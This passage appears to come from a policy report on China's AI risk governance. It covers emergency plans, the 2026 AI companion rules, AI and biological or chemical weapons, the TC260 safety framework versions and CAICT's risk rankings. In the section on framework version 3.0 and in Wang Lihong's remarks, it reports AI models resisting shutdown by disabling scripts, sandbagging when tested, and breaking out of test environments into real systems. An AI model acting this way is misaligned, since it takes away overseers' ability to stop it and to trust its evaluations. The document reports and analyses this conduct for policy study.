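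But the warnings came after the software was in use, and the guide's monitoring also applies to services that are already running. Monitoring with a keyword filter may catch a user who asks for bomb-making instructions, but it will not reveal a dangerous ability that no user has yet tried to use.

Zhang and colleagues, who want China to build on its emergency system, largely accept this point. They describe the existing mechanisms for preventing AI emergencies as "underdeveloped" and write that they are more interested in "fire-resistant building codes" than in "fire escapes". They propose putting the American-style safety framework inside the Chinese one. Developers would publish their thresholds and safeguards in the prevention phase. In the monitoring phase, they would test for dangerous abilities at set intervals, while cloud companies watched for models copying themselves.

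They want regulators to make this compulsory, and the record of voluntary promises supports their case. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues found that none had published one. Five of the other 17 signatories had not either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

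The proposal is a good answer to the objection in principle, because a regulator could require tests for dangerous abilities within the four phases. China already makes many companies assess their models before release, so the main change would be to what they test for. It is much less clear whether regulators intend to make that change. At the first meeting of TC260's new AI safety working group, on March 31, 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for the year, published four days later, were the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, safety guardrails and data protection. They did not include tests for catastrophic abilities, though some could fit under agents or guardrails, and fuller plans may follow.

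Police inspections suggest that many companies are weak even on the risks the guide does cover. On December 6, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on its checks of registered AI models and services that year. It found that most operators still put their protective resources into making models "say fewer wrong things", and had no verifiable control over how people used the models' output and data. Companies had bought security equipment they did not use and adopted rules they did not follow. Like critics of incident response, the bureau called for earlier prevention, but it recommended detecting the intent behind high-risk requests, controlling outside data sources and recording where data came from and how it was used. It did not recommend assessing what a model could do before releasing it.

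## Public health: rules on AI companions and warnings about biology

TC260 wrote its emergency guide mainly for hacking, data leaks and harmful content, but foreign analysts have also compared AI's place in Chinese policy to the place of epidemics. Chinese officials have connected AI with health to some extent by listing it next to epidemics, regulating its effects on users' health, and preparing for someone to use it to make a biological or chemical weapon. The National Health Commission, which coordinates the response to health emergencies, has had little visible part in this.

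### Lists that mention epidemics

The Third Plenum decision lists AI shortly after biosafety, and the national and Jiangxi emergency plans list it with infectious diseases. This is weak evidence that officials think of AI as a health problem, because such lists mix different kinds of hazards, including earthquakes.

The evidence that the drafters see AI as a public health problem would be stronger if they had borrowed methods from health policy. Epidemic control depends on counting cases, finding out how an illness spreads and protecting people at risk of catching it. For AI, the plans call only for monitoring and early warning, which Chinese officials request for almost every kind of danger. The signatories of the 2023 English-language extinction statement also put AI next to pandemics, but they did not ask health ministries to take charge of it.

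### The 2026 rules on AI companions

China's binding rules on AI companions are much better evidence, because they directly address harm to health. Five agencies issued these interim measures on April 10, 2026: the CAC, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The measures took effect on July 15. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* calls them the country's first regulations on AI companion services.

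The rules on AI companions cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuous emotional interaction (full text in Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't do this. It is less clear whether the rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that some users confide in every night.

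Providers must ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. Providers' other duties depend on the user's age and state of mind.

| Situation | What the provider must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A minor wants a virtual partner or relative | Refuse, because the rules ban such services for minors | 14 |
| A child under 14 wants another kind of companion service | Get a parent's or guardian's consent | 14 |
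| Someone uses the service continuously for two hours | Remind them of the time, and again every two hours | 18 |
| A user shows signs of dependence or addiction | Display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI | 18 |
| A user shows extreme emotion | Promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help | 13 |
| A user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or of a major financial loss | Intervene with help and promptly inform the guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
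| A user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without trying to prolong the conversation | 19 |

The rules also bar providers from designing these products to replace users' social contact, control their minds or make them addicted, and from flattering users into a dependence that damages their real relationships. A separate limit on content for minors covers anything that could encourage unsafe behavior, extreme emotional responses or harmful habits, according to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026). Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

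Companies have to assess a service's safety when they launch it, and when it has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how well they recognize and help people in crisis, and they submit it to the provincial internet regulator. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The maximum is about $29,000, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

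Concern about health influenced the rules. CGTN (2026) reports that a CAC official cited growing worries about mental well-being. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling online content to addressing a broader range of social harms. But the rules still control content, and their list of prohibited activities begins with content that threatens national security or violates core socialist values, followed by encouragement of suicide.

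The rules also leave enforcement to the internet regulator and other agencies outside the health system, although officials had identified a health problem. None of the five issuers is a health agency, and the article on supervision adds only the press and publication authorities by name. Article 31 requires a companion service that also provides health care to follow health regulators' rules as well. A provider that finds a suicidal user must contact the family but has no explicit duty to inform a doctor or a health authority.

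The agencies also weakened the duty that most resembled health care. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the CAC's draft of December 27, 2025 required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures". A company with millions of users would have needed many trained staff to meet the original requirement, and AI Safety in China had expected the agencies to drop demands hard to meet at scale. The agencies did strengthen the protection of children by adding the ban on virtual partners and the specific age limit for parental consent.

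Two legal scholars, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), argue that the rules define vulnerability too simply and should also consider users' mental condition. The rules give special protection to minors and older people, whereas a health agency would probably have started from illness. An adult with severe depression may be in more danger from a chatbot than a healthy seventy-year-old, but will get extra help only after showing distress.

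The CAC's draft also shows how broadly Chinese officials use the term "loss of control" (失控). Its third article called for supervision to prevent "abuse and loss of control", a phrase that the final version omits. Because the rule is about emotional chatbots, the phrase is very unlikely to have referred mainly to machines escaping their operators, but a keyword search would count the draft alongside documents that do discuss that risk.

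Dependence on a chatbot also fits poorly into the emergency system, because emergency incidents are sudden by definition and dependence usually develops over many conversations. The companion rules treat AI as a health risk roughly as governments treat gambling, as a product that harms some users over time. They are weak evidence that officials expect AI to cause anything like an epidemic.

### The regulator's warning about biology

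A pathogen made with AI's help would connect AI with epidemics far more directly. On September 10, 2026, AI Safety in China published a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", where "AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology. The headline probably refers to a September 1 press conference for the annual national cybersecurity week, at which Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of AI risk. CCTV News (2026) reported the remarks in detail.

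Biology appears in one clause of the fourth item, on misuse, between harmful online content and the loss of jobs. Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields with high ethical risks, such as biology and genetics, which may lead to breaches of the "bottom line" of research ethics. In CCTV's account, Wang did not mention pathogens, weapons or epidemics, and the clause could just as easily refer to unethical gene editing, which can harm patients without starting an outbreak.

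The headline gives the two risks equal weight, but Wang said much more about loss of control than about biology. Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which AI agents escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems. Wang said that extreme loss of control requires "high vigilance". The remarks strongly support the catastrophic-risk reading on loss of control but only weakly support it on biology.

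The Carnegie Endowment found similar ethical language about biology and genetics in an earlier document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2025). That version separately warns about weapons knowledge, so specialists close to the CAC already knew about this more dangerous possibility when Wang spoke.

If the problem is research ethics, the natural remedy is an ethics review. On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. AI Safety in China explains that these committees review projects before they begin, and that certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A committee might stop a laboratory from building a dangerous biological model, but it could do little about a terrorist who asked an existing chatbot for help, because that would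 happen outside the review process.

On September 15 a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to Beijing Daily (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China took all kinds of AI risk seriously and worked to prevent misuse, and that measures against loss of control had to keep up with the technology. Guo then pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. Guo did not mention biology, but spokespeople often avoid specifics, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. Still, a plan for biosafety or epidemics would have been closer to the subject than the general AI document Guo cited.

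### Chemicals in the arms control white paper

The central government has been more specific about chemicals. On November 27, 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. It describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". It appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger explicitly, according to AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

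The Chinese government probably worries about AI-designed viruses as well as AI-designed nerve agents. The white paper refers to a recent workshop on AI and chemical weapons, which China organized jointly with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to China's leadership in this area, and adds that Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI-driven biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

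The white paper treats AI and chemicals as an arms control problem, which is mostly work for diplomats and the military. It calls for countries to agree on global rules and "mitigate proliferation risks" from AI. For military AI, it also calls for human control of weapons, quality control and a way of responding to risks. Chinese law counts mass poisonings as public health incidents, and health officials would treat the victims of a chemical attack, but other agencies would have been responsible for preventing it.

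### The same outbreak, different institutions

English-language writers seldom treat AI-assisted pathogens as mainly a health problem either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of experts in AI, biology and technology policy. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* discusses the danger as a national security threat. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both the United States and China.

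Some Chinese experts describe the danger similarly. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of papers on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, which it presented as an international security problem. The following month, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists in London. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reports that the participants signed a statement calling AI-enabled cyberattacks and the biological misuse of AI a shared threat.

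The Chinese and English-language documents differ more on who should act, and when. Under English-language safety frameworks, a developer should find out before release whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. China's pre-release assessments deal mainly with content and security problems, and neither Wang nor Guo assigned anyone to test whether models could help with pathogens. Once people fell ill, Chinese and American agencies would divide the work in much the same way.

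Disease surveillance can help contain an outbreak wherever the pathogen comes from, but an AI model that helped cause the outbreak would still be available for another attempt. A defender of the Chinese approach could argue that surveillance is enough and health officials don't need a special plan for AI. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, makes part of this case in an essay that AI Safety in China summarizes. Xiao thinks AI could improve early warning of biological threats and decisions in an emergency. Xiao also warns that further training can remove a model's safeguards, which makes it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

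Of the four legal categories of emergency, public health ranks third as a description of how China treats AI. Accident disasters fit much better, because they include cyber incidents, for which the CAC already has grades and reporting deadlines. Social security incidents fit second best, because the security ministry fears that fabricated video could cause unrest and the police inspect AI companies. Natural disasters fit worst, since they share little more with AI than lists and a warning system. The case for a health framing would be much stronger if the National Health Commission co-signed a rule on AI companions or helped write tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

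## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, the standards committee behind the 2025 emergency guide, has written more about AI systems that escape human control than health and emergency officials, who have written very little. It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the three versions are the strongest official evidence for the catastrophic-risk reading. They also cover many ordinary risks, from badly labeled training data to foreign export controls, so a reader has to weigh the passages on extreme risks against the rest.

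### Who writes the framework, and what force it has

The CAC guides the drafting, and TC260 releases the framework during the national cybersecurity week. CNCERT, the network emergency center, organized the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two other bodies among the drafters, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support center. The change has little effect on the framework's authority, since all three bodies belong to the CAC.

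*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei as well as leading laboratories, universities and technical institutes. Companies that might resist new rules were therefore willing to put their names to a text that warns of loss of control. But the framework imposes no duties, so they gave up little by agreeing to it.

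In a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that version 3.0 is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Wen added that companies that follow it may also win more customer trust. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more authoritative than it is. The notice on version 2.0 calls that version a "technical document" of the committee.

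Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2022. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement the framework. By October, some of these standards, for labeling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks.

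Recommendations about content became enforceable before any about runaway systems did. This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. If so, its warnings about extreme risks are less likely to be a form of diplomacy. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week, and the framework has so far mainly affected Chinese standards. However, all three versions have official English translations, and its drafters described version 1.0 as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

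### From two categories of risk to three

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, including its algorithms, data and computing equipment, and 13 are "application" risks, which come from how people use it. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures.

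Version 2.0 added a third category, "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having this category, but the text of version 1.0 has only the other two. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives examples such as job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. If a company introduces an AI system to answer customers' calls, the system inventing facts is an inherent risk, a criminal using it to imitate a customer's bank is an application risk, and thousands of call center workers losing their jobs is a derivative risk.

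| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with new sections on agents and robots |
| General principle on preventing loss of control | None | Added | Kept, and now refers to agents |
| Main approach to loss of control | A future risk of AI seeking power | Human control and emergency cutoffs | Behavior that models have already shown, and possible self-acceleration |
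| Grading | A general call to grade AI systems | Three factors, five levels | The same three factors |

The framework has changed where it places loss of control. Version 1.0 lists it last of 26 risks, in a group called "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the introduction to the risk section classifies escape from human control as a derivative risk. But the framework also lists models that deceive their testers under inherent risks, and agents that launch cyberattacks on their own under application risks, so some of the most important passages are outside the derivative section.

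### Loss of control, from a future risk to present behavior

The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 lists a risk of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which AI could acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Most of this would be familiar to English-language safety researchers, although many of them do not think AI has to be self-aware to be dangerous. A system without self-awareness might still resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

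The recommended response was much more conventional. The only technical measure that the table in version 1.0 lists for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". The same measure is meant to help with AI's effects on employment, fertility and education. TC260 named one of the most extreme dangers in the English-language literature but prescribed a remedy from public safety governance, so the passage can support both readings.

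The framework also recommended emergency plans and drills for AI incidents in general, and TC260 published its draft emergency guide three months later. Organizations in sensitive sectors were to keep AI under human authorization and be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Those precautions would help a hospital whose diagnostic software failed, but would be of little use against a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

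The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, makes such passages harder to interpret. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's international security center, CISS, found no established definition of 失控 as applied to AI in Chinese writing. The word can mean that a machine stops following rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage it. A delivery robot that swerves into a crowd fits the first meaning, but not the second if its owner can still turn it off.

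TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework also uses "loss of control" for risks that don't involve AI seeking power. In version 1.0, loss of control can result when AI in finance, energy or traffic is used improperly or attacked from outside. In version 3.0, the term also appears in a passage on groups of robots, where the failure of one machine in a warehouse or on a production line can lead to a chain of accidents.

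Version 2.0 made "trustworthy application" and the prevention of loss of control one of the framework's general principles. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a system to ensure that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The drafters also recommended circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

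Some Chinese experts thought this was a major change. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, citing weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. These are individual interpretations, but the CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so it was at least comfortable with that reading.

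In version 3.0, the drafters describe some of this behavior as something models have already done. Under the risks of models they list "behavior that deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box below this entry describes three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

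- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down. They changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favorable result.
- Some models tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment. They broke out of isolation and into real systems outside.

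The drafters name no companies, though the last case resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They warn that such behavior could defeat safety constraints and human intervention, and that it makes AI harder to control or interrupt and safety test results harder to trust. The cases come from industry reports, so the box shows that the drafters followed this research and considered it credible enough to put in an official document, but not that Chinese regulators have found similar behavior in their own tests.

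The explanation of the danger has also changed. The dangerous AI in version 1.0 becomes self-aware and seeks power, while in these passages of version 3.0 it is trying to finish a task or get a good score. The section on cybersecurity describes how an agent with a legitimate goal might overstep the rules, form its own intention to attack and then break into other systems. Researchers writing in English often make the same argument, that an AI system can do great harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Version 3.0 adds that a serious case could cause a large cybersecurity incident "without warning" (无预警), which is a problem for an emergency system that relies on warnings.

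The shutdown cases also weaken the case for one-click control, one of the remedies in version 2.0. It works only if the system stops when someone clicks, and the models described in the box disabled the scripts meant to stop them. An outside switch that cuts off power or network access would be harder to defeat, at least until a model had copied itself elsewhere.

TC260 lists this behavior after invented facts, unreliable safeguards and malicious prompts, as if it were another product fault. The International AI Safety Report similarly puts loss of control under "malfunctions", so this classification does not mean that TC260 considers the problem minor.

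Version 3.0 keeps the usual general response to AI risk. Its principle on loss of control calls for stronger measures against "prominent risks" such as agents going out of control, and for international consensus. It then repeats Xi's formula of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times.

### Weapons knowledge

Version 1.0 was already close to the English-language safety frameworks on weapons. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and called this a serious risk to national, economic and public health security. American AI companies test for nearly the same risk when they measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

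However, TC260 did not propose such a test. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, removing features that people might abuse, and tracing how customers use AI to keep them from making weapons of mass destruction with it. Version 1.0 has ten guidelines for developers. Several call for regular safety tests and detailed reports, but none mentions weapons, so a company could follow all ten without learning whether its model could help a terrorist.

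Version 2.0 has a fuller warning, about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" that relate to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to losing control of dangerous knowledge rather than of a machine. Sheehan and Singer consider this warning perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Version 2.0 also warns that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question.

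The framework again proposed excluding sensitive data from training as one countermeasure. This would reduce the risk from what a model learns in training much more than the risk from what it looks up afterward. A developer would also need to control which sources the model can search, and test how it uses them.

Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, make the problem harder. Version 2.0 warned that they would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they find its countermeasure unsatisfying. It calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which doesn't address criminals who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

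Version 3.0 states more plainly that users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The same entry criticizes closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. Both criticisms are fair. But Chinese companies have released many of the leading open models and helped write the text, so it was unlikely to single out open models for blame.

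### Grading risks before an accident

TC260's framework grades AI before anything has gone wrong, unlike China's work-safety rules, which grade an accident by the deaths, injuries and losses it has caused.

Version 1.0 proposed, only in general terms, that officials classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and test them according to their level of risk. It also proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reached a certain threshold, but did not give a number. California's law similarly uses computing power to decide which developers it covers, but specifies the amount.

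In version 2.0, a system's risk grade depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An agent that controls a power grid might deserve a high grade even if it has only a few operators, while a music recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users might do little harm if it fails.

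This system is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the accident grades are because it includes the level of intelligence. A regulator could give a model a high grade for its capabilities, before anyone has died. But the grade would depend on how regulators combined the three factors. A developer's most capable model may have very few users during private testing, so a method that weighted scale heavily could underrate it. California's law addresses this by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

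Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters expect sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields. A financial regulator can decide how dangerous a trading system is, and a health regulator can do the same for diagnostic software. But general-purpose models, and the risk that they might escape control, do not belong to any one sector. The CAC would be the obvious agency to grade such models.

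Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and calls for measures that match the level of risk. Its appendix on grading takes up about three of the Chinese text's 48 pages, while another on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine. Wen, the legal scholar, explained that agents now receive so much attention because their actions online can spill over into the physical world. Before large models, Wen said, people mostly carried behavior and information from the physical world into online spaces.

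### Self-improvement, catastrophe and human survival

The preface to version 3.0 warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then makes further improvements even faster. Many English-language writers fear that this could leave people unable to keep up. After discussing cyberattacks and the spread of online risks to the physical world, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), as models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

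*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a newspaper column (Thorbecke, 2026), describes this passage as a warning that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend. The Chinese wording is stronger, since 已显现出 means that the trend has already appeared. The drafters are less certain about the consequences and leave open whether people will lose control. They also don't give the subject its own section. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Party's journal *Qiushi* published a stronger warning two months later, that AI might threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion".

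The opening paragraph on principles in version 3.0 calls for active study of "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). The corresponding part of version 1.0 has no such phrase. Version 3.0's wording is unusually direct for an official Chinese document because it uses the same term as English-language policy writers and applies it explicitly to AI.

The wording is also very vague. The principles do not define a catastrophe by deaths, costs or causes. Studying guidelines is also a much weaker commitment than adopting them. "Consensus" could mean agreement among governments, in which case the work might proceed only as fast as international talks. It could also mean agreement among Chinese experts and companies, which would be easier to reach.

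The same sentence in the 2026 version calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The official English text of version 1.0 already had "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". Both versions also give preventing and defusing risks as their starting point and ultimate goal. These two statements are in some tension, and a company and a safety regulator could each quote the one it preferred. But calling development the first priority makes it hard to argue that the framework would support slowing AI development as a precaution.

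In the next paragraph, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks that endanger the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human "survival and development" (生存发展). The equivalent list in version 1.0 had only the first three. The new phrase might remind English-language readers of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the loss of humanity's potential. The resemblance may be accidental, since "survival and development" is a common pairing in Chinese political language.

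In the sentence before it, the framework promises to be tolerant of AI research and applications. It recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can make mistakes and correct them. This is sensible for most products, but it does not work for a risk to human survival, because nobody could correct the mistake afterward. The two sentences presumably refer to different kinds of AI, but the framework does not explain how an official should tell them apart.

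### How much of the framework concerns extreme risks

Only two of the 26 risks in version 1.0 concern weapons and uncontrollable AI. Fourteen, more than half the total, cover more ordinary concerns. Five of these are about the collection, quality or leakage of data. Four are about misleading, harmful or politically sensitive content, including "cognitive warfare". Another four are about supply chains, computing infrastructure and flaws that spread through shared software and models. The last is about fraud and other crimes, which are also part of another entry on fake images and voices that can defeat identity checks. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China nevertheless described the "treatment of frontier AI risks" in version 1.0 as "substantial". That is fair compared with the draft national standard of May 2024, which left out the long-term risks.

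The balance in version 3.0 is similar, at least for inherent risks. Of the 17 entries in that category, seven concern data and three concern computing power, components and supply chains. Only one concerns a model acting against its operators' wishes. One supply-chain entry blames "certain countries" for using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. This falls easily within *anquan*, though an English-language report on AI safety would be unlikely to count it as a risk.

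The section on robots is closer to industrial safety. It describes machines that misread their surroundings, injure people in factories, operating rooms or traffic, and set off chains of accidents when many of them work together. Someone who read only these passages would find the public-safety reading obviously correct.

The warning about self-improvement, the call for guidelines on catastrophe, the mention of human survival, the principle on loss of control, and the entry and box on models' behavior would together fill less than one of the 48 Chinese pages. This figure understates official interest somewhat, because the derivative risks and the long appendix on agents also bear on human control. Counting entries is biased too, because engineers know of many distinct ways in which data can go wrong, so data gets many entries, while a danger with less history may get only one however seriously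 the drafters take it. California's lawmakers also defined catastrophic risk in only a few paragraphs, but those paragraphs have force because other parts of the law require companies to act on them. TC260's framework has no equivalent requirements.

Publicity for version 3.0 gives a better idea of what officials plan to do first. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes experts from both bodies that Xinhua names as drafters. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support center, identifies two gaps in current practice. One is the lack of regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The other is weak coordination on risks that involve both AI and the protection of data and personal information. The report does not mention catastrophe, self-improvement or models that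 resist shutdown.

Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This system could be useful for frontier risks if it included tests for dangerous abilities. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating such risks, and that the science of measuring them was immature everywhere. The box in version 3.0 describes models that recognize a test and hide what they can do, a further difficulty that inspectors do not face when checking for contaminated data.

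The CAC has overseen three versions of the framework, and the material on loss of control has become more prominent and more specific. That makes it less convincing to dismiss the extreme passages as the work of scientists, left in by officials who saw no harm in them. Sheehan and Singer see in version 2.0 an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks that may be emerging. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from May 2026, one speaker argued that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Version 3.0, which came out four months later, fits that description well, since its drafters describe models breaking out of tests and then ask for further study of what to do about catastrophe.

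## Reports by Chinese experts and state-affiliated institutes

TC260's latest framework calls for more study of catastrophic AI risks. Chinese institutes had already begun this work, but they disagree about its urgency. In November 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry gave loss of control a fairly low priority. The same month, experts working for a conference organization close to the CAC warned that AI could threaten human survival.

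### CAICT's ranking

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, helps set AI standards, tests models and organizes companies' safety pledges. On November 24, 2025, it released a 58-page report on AI safety, which AI Safety in China summarized in its 24th issue. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, gives the same test results, so it evidently covers the same report.

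CAICT ranks risks by three factors: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Chatbots in certain industries leaking data |
| Medium to low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI |
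| Low | Limited in scope, or not yet a threat to the physical world | Uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT accepts that loss of control would be extremely harmful, but ranks it below data leaks from chatbots because it does not expect loss of control soon. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The expected-value reasoning that Greaves describes could reverse this order. If loss of control had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, far worse than almost any data leak. In CAICT's scheme, a low likelihood can outweigh even a very high severity. The third factor may add to this effect, because a technology that barely exists is unlikely to cause harm soon. The scheme may therefore lower a distant danger's priority twice for much the same reason.

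CAICT could reply that nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that regulators need to decide what to work on this year. This is a reasonable way to plan ordinary regulation, but it works less well for a disaster that people have to prevent from happening even once.

*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly grades the risks of language models as high, medium or low, using real incidents and a scoring method adapted from computer security. Using real incidents makes the grades less speculative, but is little help in grading a kind of accident that has never happened.

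CAICT's report discusses frontier risks in little depth. It divides them into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and illustrates the second with AI agents that conversed in a non-human language. This is weak evidence of self-awareness, because programs don't need to be aware of anything to exchange signals that people cannot follow. The report also leaves out biological, chemical and nuclear risks. AI Safety in China described this omission as surprising, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

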